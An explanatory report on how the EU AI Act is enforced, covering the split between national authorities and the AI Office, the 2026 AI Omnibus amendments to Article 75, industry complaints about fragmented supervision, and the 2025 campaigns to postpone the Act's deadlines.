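# What the tech industry wants from AI Act enforcement: one EU supervisor or national authorities

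## Who enforces the AI Act, and how is the work divided between Brussels and the member states?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes effect in stages and binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants with another company's software. The law also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system, the finished product that people use. This distinction is central to much of the argument about supervision, because the authority responsible for a model is often not the one responsible for the products that other companies build on it.

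The rules cover four main things:

- **Prohibited practices.** The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring. A 2026 amendment adds systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and sets 2 December 2026 as the date from which that ban applies.
- **High-risk systems.** These are legal, but providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, such as a medical device or a lift.
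- **Transparency duties.** Under Article 50, people must learn that they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark AI-generated content as such.
- **General-purpose AI models.** These can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. Their providers owe documentation, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to public safety or democratic processes, for example.

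A company that follows harmonised standards, European technical standards written for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the high-risk requirements. The standards are late, which is one reason the high-risk duties will now start only in December 2027 and August 2028.

### National authorities, the AI Office and the Board

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which national enforcement remains dominant. The basic unit is the market surveillance authority, a national body that checks AI systems once they are on sale and can demand documents, test systems, order corrections and impose fines. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, and many were late.

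The rules on the European Commission's *Article 74* page divide enforcement by sector as well as by country, so one member state can have several authorities. For AI in a medical device, the default supervisor is the national authority that already supervises medical devices. For a high-risk system that a bank uses in its lending, it is the national financial supervisor. For high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, governments must appoint the data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. A government can depart from some of these defaults if it keeps the authorities coordinated, so the division of work differs from one country to the next. Member states also set their own penalty rules, within ceilings in the Act. Authorities can run joint investigations when a type of high-risk system poses a serious risk in two or more countries.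 If one authority objects to another's restriction of a system, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified.

The arrangement is much simpler for general-purpose models. The Commission has exclusive power over them and exercises it through the AI Office, which is part of its digital department, DG CONNECT, and not an independent agency. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for withholding information, or for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until its power to fine began on 2 August 2026.

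The third body is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state. A national representative chairs it. The AI Office supplies the secretariat and attends the meetings but has no vote, according to the European Commission's *Article 65* page. The Board's job is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states, in the wording on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 66* page. It can issue recommendations and help authorities coordinate, but it cannot order a national authority to open or drop a case or to read the law in a particular way.

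### Article 75 in three versions

OpenAI makes both the model GPT-5 and the system ChatGPT, and Google and Mistral also build products on their own models. If Brussels supervises the model and national authorities supervise the system, each company answers to both for what is in practice a single product. Article 75 deals with this overlap, and lawmakers have already rewritten it once.

Under the original 2024 Act, where the same provider had developed both model and system, the AI Office had "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" of the system, along with all the powers of a market surveillance authority. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces this wording together with recital 161, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital was firmer than the article, assigning such systems to the EU level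 "to avoid overlapping competences" and leaving national authorities responsible "in all other cases". But recitals guide interpretation and do not create powers, and nothing in the article made the AI Office's role exclusive. It was also unclear how the AI Office would fine the provider of a system, since the Commission's own fining power covered models and the penalties for systems fell under national law.

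The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) would have made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these same-provider systems and for any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Such platforms and search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission already designates and supervises them under the Digital Services Act. The proposal excluded only systems related to products under Annex I. It left the AI Office's enforcement powers, including fines, to a later implementing act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission itself adopts. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

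**The adopted text (July 2026).** The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the AI Omnibus. It keeps both categories and the word "exclusively", but widens the first category. The model and the system no longer have to come from the same legal entity, as long as their providers belong to the same "undertaking", an EU law term that can cover a whole corporate group. A company therefore cannot move supervision of its chatbot from Brussels to a national authority by having a subsidiary release it.

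In exchange, national authorities kept more than the Commission had offered them. The AI Office has no exclusive competence over same-provider or same-group systems in four cases:

1. systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I;
2. systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity;
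3. systems "provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", in so far as they fall under Article 74(6);
4. systems in point 8 of Annex III "as regards the administration of justice".

The third exception is badly drafted. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, while the rules for police and border systems are in Article 74(8). If the Article 74(6) condition applies to all three groups, the exception never covers police and border authorities. Lawmakers presumably meant the condition to limit only the part about financial institutions, but a court might have to decide. The exception is also narrow because it covers only systems that these bodies *provide*, and few police forces or banks train a general-purpose model and build a system on it. The fourth exception covers only part of point 8, which includes both courts and elections.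 It exempts only the court systems, so the AI Office still supervises a same-provider system meant to influence how people vote.

All four exceptions qualify the first category alone. For systems inside very large platforms and search engines there are none.

The AI Office also has exclusive competence over a deployer, or user of AI, only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. National authorities keep their power over other deployers. The Commission's draft had no such limit. The table applies the adopted rules to some typical cases.

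| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A language model on sale to other companies | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the model's own developer, or from a company in the same group | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| An employer using recruitment software from a model's own developer | National authority for the employer, AI Office for the developer |
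| An AI assistant inside a very large online platform, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| AI in a medical device, even if one company made both device and model | National authority for the device, AI Office for the model |

The third row matters most for judging the size of the shift. Most European companies that sell AI products do not train general-purpose models, and the AI Omnibus leaves their supervision with national authorities. A single supervisor mainly benefits model developers and the largest platforms, which is relevant to interpreting industry's views of the change.

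Parliament and the member states also wrote the Commission's enforcement powers into Articles 75a to 75d of the Act, rather than let the Commission write them later. The AI Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding it in breach. Fines follow the Act's general scale for AI systems, which runs up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches. The AI Office can add daily penalty payments to force a company to comply. It must share its preliminary findings with a company before ruling against it, and the company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

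National authorities keep a role even where they have lost jurisdiction. An authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and within four months the AI Office must either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. The authority cannot compel the AI Office to act. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system on that country's market. It must also help when a national authority cannot complete a high-risk case because it cannot get information about the underlying model. If the authority asks, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

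The new Article 75 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The high-risk duties have not begun yet, so for now the AI Office's work on systems can cover little more than prohibited practices and transparency.

### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had hoped to finish in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a disagreement over Annex I delayed them. They disagreed about how far the AI Act should cover AI in products that were already regulated. The two sides reached political agreement on 7 May, and the final text largely moved machinery from the Act to its own sectoral law.

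Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk deadline it was meant to postpone. The final text includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office but no staffing figure.

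### The GDPR's lead authority

People who argue about AI Act enforcement often have in mind the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. National authorities enforce the GDPR, but in cross-border cases they must cooperate through a system known as the "one-stop shop". The authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the case for the whole EU. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if they object and cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision, a power that the AI Board lacks. Critics say this system makes enforcement slow or weak. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a single authority in Dublin leads many of the largest cases, and complainants elsewhere have waited years for a result.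 Critics also object to forum shopping, because a company can in effect pick its regulator by choosing where to set up. The Irish authority has since imposed some of the largest GDPR fines, though it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 only after the European board overruled its draft decision, which included no fine. The EU has also adopted new procedural rules for cross-border cases. The AI Act has no lead authority for AI systems, so a company deals with the authorities of every country where it sells, unless its product falls under Article 75, in which case it deals mainly with Brussels.

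## What do companies say goes wrong when 27 countries enforce one law?

Most of companies' objections to national enforcement are predictions, because the duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. Companies base these predictions on the law's structure and their experience with the GDPR.

### Divergent readings and multiple reports

In its 14 October 2025 reply to the Commission's call for evidence on simplifying digital law, Meta (2025) objects first to the number of regulators inside each country. It says some governments have named more than ten authorities, with uneven expertise and independence. All of them must apply requirements that Meta considers vague, such as those on risk management and human oversight.

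One country's authority might accept spot checks as human oversight of a recruitment tool, while another country's expects a person to review every rejection. The AI Board's advice binds neither authority. A company selling the tool in both countries would have to build two versions or follow the stricter interpretation everywhere, perhaps for years, until a court settles the question.

Meta also says that a company may have to notify and deal with over 130 authorities about a single incident, because the Act has no procedure for handling cross-border incidents in one place. Under Article 73, providers report a serious incident to the authorities of the member states where it occurred, so Meta's figure is a worst case that would apply only if a failure reached every country and nearly every sector at once. A fault in a popular product could still mean 15 or 20 separate reports, with each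 regulator asking its own follow-up questions.

Meta wrote this before the AI Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of AI products like Meta's. The complaint now applies less to Meta's main products than to a start-up that builds on someone else's model.

In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), the European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups and small companies, worries as much about overlap between laws as about differences between countries. A start-up that handles personal data may face an AI regulator, a data protection authority and a telecoms regulator, with no clear rule on which goes first. The Forum fears parallel investigations and conflicting guidance. It also says that fragmentation helps large incumbents, because they have legal departments while start-up founders have to do the paperwork themselves. A single AI supervisor would remove only part of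 this problem, since the data protection and telecoms regulators would remain.

### Article 82 and the national registers

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include many of the largest technology companies, makes a more specific complaint about Article 82. This article applies when a high-risk system meets all the Act's requirements but a national authority still considers it a danger to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and can set the deadline.

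DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) asks the EU to delete this power. DIGITALEUROPE argues that the single market suffers if only some countries demand extra measures, and that if countries copy one another's demands, the Act's scope grows without the legislature deciding to expand it. It believes a company that complies with the Act should be able to sell throughout the EU without further conditions. The Commission did not include the idea in its AI Omnibus proposal. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) repeats the request and calls the grounds for using the power "overly broad and indeterminate".

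Two things weaken this objection somewhat. The Commission must review the national authority's measure and decide whether it is justified, though DIGITALEUROPE calls that oversight vague. Similar clauses are also common in EU product law, including the Radio Equipment Directive, because legislators cannot foresee every danger when they write the requirements. The objection is stronger for fundamental rights. Regulators have long experience of judging when a lift or a radio is unsafe, but very little of judging when a compliant recruitment tool still threatens people's rights, so national authorities could easily disagree.

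DIGITALEUROPE also complains about registers. Providers enter most Annex III systems in one EU database, but Article 49(5) sends systems used in critical infrastructure to national registers. That could create 27 lists of where AI helps run power and water networks, with different levels of security. DIGITALEUROPE objects to more than fragmentation, since it wants to abolish the EU database too.

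Companies also worry about national guidance. The Act requires them to take steps to ensure their staff understand the AI they use, and the Commission proposed that it and the member states "encourage" such training. DIGITALEUROPE expects this to produce uncoordinated national guidance and codes of practice that gradually turn a flexible duty into a detailed one.

### How many countries have appointed their authorities?

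Only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the deadline of 2 August 2025, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a study of national plans. A week earlier, 13 governments had not publicly announced any authority and 21 had not sent an implementing bill to parliament. Pinto attributes the delays to disputes between agencies over powers (as in France), slow legislatures (as in Luxembourg) and elections (as in Germany). The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that misses the deadline, according to its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

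Progress since then has been slow. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 member states. These are the national authorities that outsiders are supposed to approach first. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors independent assessors of AI systems. Another 12, including France, Germany and Spain, had pending bills, announcements or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

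The number has probably risen since June. The lower house of Poland's parliament had just passed its bill, and Germany's government had approved one in February. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a survey dated 1 September, finds some kind of governance model in every member state except Bulgaria. But it lists main authorities for Austria and Belgium that in June were only expected to get the job, so it may include plans as well as appointments.

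Companies are therefore right that the national system was not ready. But that complaint is different from the one about too many regulators, and for now the first problem limits the second, because a country without an authority cannot issue a conflicting reading of the law.

### Why the counts run from 41 to 2,000

Pinto could examine 14 national plans, including unofficial ones from Bulgaria and Germany. Four countries planned only one market surveillance authority, while seven planned between five and 13. The 14 plans listed 70 authorities in total, an average of five per country. At that rate, all 27 EU countries would have 135, so Meta's figure of "over 130" is plausible, although Meta does not say how it reached that number.

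The law firm CMS gives the largest count of authorities in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It counts national and regional product regulators across 38 categories, down to the economic inspectorate of Madeira, because these regulators also supervise the AI inside products. This overstates the total, because the categories include cosmetics, tobacco and crystal glass, which the product laws in Annex I don't cover. CMS also treats the list as proof that every government met the August 2025 deadline, but Pinto's findings contradict this.

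| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 41 (Cabas Arráiz) | Market surveillance authorities identified in 30 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) |
| 70 (Pinto) | Market surveillance authorities named in 14 national plans, leaving out product regulators that the plans do not mention |
| Over 130 (Meta) | Authorities a company might have to deal with after one incident; no method given |
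| About 2,000 (CMS) | National and regional product regulators in 38 categories, whether or not they will ever see an AI system |
| Over 2,200 (CMS) | The same, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights and can demand documents about high-risk systems |

The lowest figure cannot be complete either, since Ireland alone has designated 15 authorities.

A company will deal with far fewer regulators than most of these totals suggest. The maker of an AI component for lifts has to satisfy the lift regulator in each country where it sells, but not the tobacco inspectors. Pinto found that in France, which has 17 authorities, one to three are often responsible for a given area. For a company selling in all 27 countries, between 27 and 80 regulators seems a fairer estimate than 130, though even that is a lot for a small firm.

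CMS also gives the best argument for having many regulators. AI is becoming part of every product and service, so nobody can supervise a bank properly without supervising the AI it uses. Having a separate body supervise that AI would remove the differences between countries but split oversight of each sector between two regulators. CMS still expects some unpredictability in the first years.

### Has anyone found two authorities in conflict?

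Meta, DIGITALEUROPE and the European AI Forum do not cite a case in which two national authorities have read the AI Act differently. This is unsurprising, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and the prohibitions, in force since February 2025, had no national enforcer in most countries for more than a year. Officials also talk about the problem as a risk. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that differing structures and approaches, along with shortages of capacity, created "risks of inconsistency", and that officials saw no quick solution.

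The nearest thing to an actual case is in Hungary, which changed its law in 2025 to let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches. Digital-rights groups said this broke the Act's limits on biometric surveillance. Later that year, epicenter.works and 30 other organisations complained to the Commission that it had failed to respond. If the groups are right, people in Hungary already have less protection than the Act promises. But the complaint is about a failure to enforce a ban, and no company faces contradictory orders because of it.

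Penalties are already uneven. The 31 organisations point out that a country that has not passed its own law on penalties has no penalties to apply. Two companies could break the same prohibition in different countries and only one would face a fine.

The best evidence for the companies' prediction is each government's choice of regulator. Nine of the 14 plans Pinto studied gave the data protection authority a role in market surveillance, and the other five excluded it. Italy has since given the main role to its cybersecurity agency, and Hungary to the minister for enterprise development. Pinto reports that one reason given in Germany's draft law for the exclusion was to remove barriers to innovation, since data protection authorities "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights". Those authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The German government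 and its critics evidently both expect the choice of regulator to affect how strictly the law is applied. If they are right, a cybersecurity agency in one country and a data protection authority in another will sometimes decide similar cases differently under the same law.

### Two lessons from the GDPR

Meta sees the GDPR as a warning about having too many regulators. It counts more than 40 data protection authorities and blames them and differing national laws for inconsistent rules and "unfair sanctions". There are more authorities than member states mainly because Germany has regional ones. Meta also says that the GDPR's one-stop shop is not a true one, and that the European Data Protection Board is unaccountable and unable to deliver timely or predictable results.

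Meta quotes Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on research finding that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American competitors. That figure covers the effect of the whole law, so it provides little evidence of how much having many regulators adds to the cost.

Industry does not fully agree about the GDPR's one-stop shop. The European AI Forum also says that GDPR enforcement varies from country to country, but it thinks the AI Act lacks a one-stop shop and should copy the GDPR's.

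Privacy campaigners complain of too little enforcement and point to the long waits for decisions from Dublin. In their letter, epicenter.works and its co-signatories do not mention the GDPR, but they express a similar fear about the AI Act, that rights remain "hollow promises" if no authority has the staff and legal powers to enforce them.

Companies and campaigners both say that cases take too long and that the outcome depends too heavily on which country's regulator handles them. Both can cite Meta's record €1.2 billion fine, which other countries' regulators forced on an Irish authority that had proposed no fine. Critics can say that the Irish authority was too soft, and Meta can say that a company cannot plan when the penalty can change that much. DIGITALEUROPE and the 31 organisations also agree that national AI authorities are late and poorly prepared, and that this is a serious problem.

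Companies and campaigners disagree about what a more consistent regulator should do. Meta wants every digital regulator to have innovation as a formal objective, and it complains that data protection authorities treat privacy as an absolute right. Applying the same lenient interpretation of the law in all 27 countries would resolve most of what the companies complain about, but it would worsen the problem campaigners see.

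Centralising the work would not guarantee strong enforcement either. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that shortages of staff and money have hampered enforcement of the Act, and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

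## What did the 2025 calls to "stop the clock" ask for, and what came of them?

The phrase "stop the clock" entered the AI Act debate in early June 2025, when Poland, then holder of the rotating Council presidency, suggested postponing parts of the law. The Czech government wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce the same week, Helzer and Torres (2025) endorsed Poland's suggestion.

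The duties for providers of general-purpose models were to start on 2 August 2025, but the code of practice explaining them, due in May, had not appeared. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems would follow a year later, and their harmonised standards were far behind schedule. Companies used the slogan "stop the clock" for both problems, but they disagreed about how long the delay should last, which rules it should cover and what the extra time was for.

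### Seven versions of the demand

The best-known call came in an open letter of 3 July 2025 from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The signatories asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, so that companies could prepare and lawmakers could simplify the rules. Press counts of the signatories vary. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) repeats the Financial Times's figure of 44 chief executives, while RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists 50 employers. The Initiative's site now shows 58 names, presumably because some people signed late. The signatories include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz. Mistral also signed, but most of the others use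 AI models rather than train them, and none of the big American developers is on the list.

A few days earlier, about 30 start-up founders and investors had asked for a pause of no fixed length. They wanted it to last until the law was clear, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted their letter after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. One supporter told Sifted that bigger companies could afford the lawyers and would "probably be fine".

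CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, made an equally open-ended request in *AI Act* (2025), a statement of 26 June. It wanted implementation postponed until every missing element was in place, and it specifically mentioned the rules for general-purpose models.

DIGITALEUROPE had made a narrower and more precise request on 4 June. It asked for each high-risk requirement to start automatically 12 months after the standard for it came out, so if a standard became available on 2 July 2026, its requirement would start on 2 July 2027. For general-purpose models, it asked for an exemption rather than a postponement. Models already on the market would have to meet only the copyright duties until their developers changed them enough to create a distinct new model. This could help developers of existing models more than a two-year delay, because the exemption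 has no fixed end date.

Small companies made their own request for a delay. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti (2025), head of the association DIGITAL SME, asked that enforcement of the high-risk rules against small and medium-sized firms begin at least six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were all working. Sandboxes are supervised test environments where companies can try out a system before selling it. In May 2025 only Spain had one ready, and the EU project helping governments set them up would not deliver its final guidance until July 2026, a month before the deadline.

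BDI (2025), the main German industry federation, asked for a 24-month delay to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and a delay of at least 24 months to its high-risk rules. It also asked for the Act's transition periods to be tied to the standards. More generally, it proposed 36 months after standards become available as a principle for EU digital laws.

Meta went furthest, asking the Commission in October to pause the whole Act indefinitely while lawmakers rewrote it, and to delete Chapter V, which contains all the rules on general-purpose models. Meta's main objection to that chapter is that it regulates the underlying technology rather than uses of AI, and it calls the computing-power threshold for "systemic risk" a poor measure of danger. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign a letter asking for postponement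 because it did not go far enough.

| Who asked | When general-purpose model rules would start | When Annex III high-risk rules would start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Champions Initiative | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Start-up founders and investors | When the law is clear | When the law is clear |
| CCIA Europe | When the missing guidance is ready | When the missing standards are ready |
| DIGITALEUROPE | August 2025, with existing models largely exempt | 12 months after each standard |
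| Toffaletti, for DIGITAL SME | No request | For smaller firms, at least six months after standards, guidance and sandboxes are working |
| BDI | August 2027 | August 2028 or later |
| Meta | Never | After a reform of the Act |
| Original law | August 2025 | August 2026 |

### Why missing standards matter

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. A recruitment tool, for example, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a number or a test. A harmonised standard sets out what to measure, how to test it and what to document. Without one, the company has to choose its own method and persuade the regulator that it is good enough. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges that the Act allows this but says it can be more work. If the regulator disagrees after the product is on sale, the company may have to redesign the product.

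Missing standards also make it more likely that countries will interpret the Act differently, as companies fear, Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told Sifted. The e-commerce software firm Mirakl, another signatory, gave a more specific example in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). A company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's AI system takes on the heavier duties of a provider, but Mirakl said nobody could tell it what counts as substantial. It was comfortable with 90% of the Act.

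*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, supports this argument from outside industry, warning that slow work on standards and late national authorities could fragment the law. The standards were officially due in August 2025, but DIGITALEUROPE reported that the committee drafting them privately expected the first in mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026. According to Toffaletti, the European standards bodies had published 15 of their 45 planned standards by October 2025.

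The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models. The AI Office is their only supervisor, so there was never a danger of 27 national authorities interpreting the rules differently. Their providers were waiting for the code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025, and they already had a year to adjust before they could be fined.

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to delete the Commission's power under Article 41 to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. It thinks the prospect of a substitute discourages companies from investing in the standards process. But if the law waits for standards and nobody can provide a substitute, the start date depends entirely on committees in which companies are heavily involved.

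Delay also cannot change who enforces the Act. A postponement gives slow governments time to appoint their regulators, which helps with the unreadiness companies complained about, but the same national authorities would still take up the same powers and could still disagree. Good standards would reduce the disagreements without ending them, since a standard on accuracy does not settle whether a particular tool is high-risk. Meta seems to have recognised this, as it wanted to use the pause partly to reconsider the whole system of national oversight.

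### The replies of July 2025

The Commission answered the day after the Champions letter. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", and pointed out that the deadlines were legally binding. The Commission cannot suspend a law that Parliament and the Council have adopted, but it could still propose an amendment to delay the deadlines. IAPP notes that another spokesperson said all options remained open for the simplification package planned for later that year. The general-purpose model rules started on 2 August, as scheduled.

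Opponents of delay replied on 9 July in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Forty-three organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer federation BEUC, signed it, as did nine individual experts. They said that delaying or reopening the Act could undermine accountability and hard-won rights, and that "simplification" was becoming a cover for deregulation. They cited an earlier simplification package on corporate sustainability that had weakened the laws it was meant to simplify.

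The signatories also said that companies complaining about the late standards were mainly responsible for them. If so, a delay would reward those companies. The letter cites research on industry's influence over the standards committees, but that influence doesn't show that companies held up the work, and the letter gives no other evidence that they did. DIGITALEUROPE says the committees had to write many standards from scratch because no international ones fitted the Act, and the two explanations could both be true.

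Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would make the law lose the momentum it needs to work.

### From movable dates to fixed ones

By November the Commission had changed course, and its AI Omnibus proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that adequate support for compliance was available. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the rules would apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for products under Annex I. Without such a decision, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so the longest possible delays were 16 and 12 months respectively.

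This resembled what DIGITALEUROPE had requested in June, but companies disliked it. CCIA Europe called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" in its January position paper, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), and said six months was too short. It asked lawmakers to drop the Commission decision and make the two final dates fixed. DIGITALEUROPE still considered a link to standards "conceptually sound" but did not want to depend on the Commission's judgement of when support was adequate. The objection is reasonable, because a company planning a product two years ahead can plan more easily around a late date than around one that might be brought forward at six months' notice.

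In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE also asked lawmakers to split the package, first passing a short law under an accelerated procedure to postpone the high-risk rules, then debating changes to the Act's substance more slowly. It argued that keeping the two together forced Parliament and the Council to accept a modest reform quickly or lose the delay. EU laws had taken an average of about 20 months to negotiate in the previous parliamentary term, and lawmakers had only a few months for the AI Omnibus. CCIA Europe had suggested the same split as a fallback if talks stalled.

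Rights groups also complained about the process, but for different reasons from DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted more time to cut the Act back. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, sent before the final negotiations, called the proposal "procedurally deeply flawed" because it went well beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised. These groups did not want the Commission to reopen the Act in this way at all.

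Lawmakers did not split the package, and they finished it just before the August deadline. They did give companies the fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council largely accept industry's reasoning, citing delays with standards and national authorities and the risk of "divergent interpretation" between countries.

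However, fixed dates bring back the original risk that standards will arrive too late. In February, DIGITALEUROPE expected several standards to be ready only in late 2026 or in 2027. Companies say they need 12 months with the standards before the Annex III rules start, and any standard that arrives after December 2026 will leave them less than that. Under the preamble, the Commission is to have the supporting material ready "in due time", but the law does not postpone the rules again if the material is late.

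The delay also lets more systems avoid most of the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly. The preamble extends this to later copies of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged product for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Before the AI Omnibus, the cut-off for such a tool was August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers and banks have no equivalent deadline. This supports the rights groups' claim that postponement weakens accountability, although software that changes often will lose the exemption sooner.

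### What lawmakers did not delay

The AI Omnibus did not suspend the existing prohibitions or the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The Champions, BDI, CCIA Europe and Meta failed to get relief for model developers. Most transparency duties also started on schedule on 2 August 2026.

The one concession on transparency was extra time to mark AI-generated content under Article 50(2). Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had originally proposed six months, until 2 February 2027, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, but lawmakers cut that to four. CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE had both asked for 12 months, and wanted the extra time to also cover deployers, who must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text under Article 50(4).

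When negotiators reached their deal in May 2026, CCIA Europe called the high-risk delay "the bare minimum" and said developers and deployers would have almost no time to meet the labelling rules by 2 August. The complaint about time was fair for new systems and for deployers, who got no grace period, but less so for providers of existing systems, who had four more months for marking. CCIA Europe had a stronger case on guidance, because the code of practice and guidelines on labelling were still unfinished three months before the rules began. The European Commission has since published the guidelines, and a voluntary code on marking now exists. In January CCIA Europe had also raised a problem that a short delay would not solve. It said there was still no effective way to mark AI-generated text, and that marking computer code could stop it from working properly.

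## Do companies want a single EU supervisor, a lead member state or closer coordination?

Companies' preferences depend on the product. DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA Europe both accept EU-level supervision of chatbots and other systems made by the developer of the underlying model. For AI inside medical devices or machinery, both want the existing product regulators to stay in charge. They differ on the many other systems, such as a start-up's recruitment tool. DIGITALEUROPE asked in 2025 for more supervision at EU level, while CCIA Europe wants national authorities to accept one another's decisions.

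A lead member state has fewer supporters. The European AI Forum asked for a one-stop shop like the GDPR's, and Meta treats a national lead regulator as one of two acceptable arrangements.

### DIGITALEUROPE's case for an independent AI Office

In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to turn the AI Office into an independent body with "expanded EU-level supervisory powers". It argued that companies sell AI across borders, while the Office's supervision was mostly limited to general-purpose models. It did not say which systems the Office should take over or what national authorities would keep.

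DIGITALEUROPE wants the AI Office to be independent for two reasons. The Office drafts secondary rules and guidance, interprets them, and investigates and fines companies under them, which DIGITALEUROPE considers a conflict of interest. It is also part of a Commission department, so politicians could influence its cases. Both risks are real, but independence would not necessarily help companies. During trade talks with Washington, a commissioner might want officials to go easy on an American developer, and an independent office could ignore that. Companies can challenge the Office's decisions in court, which limits the damage if officials defend their own guidance too stubbornly.

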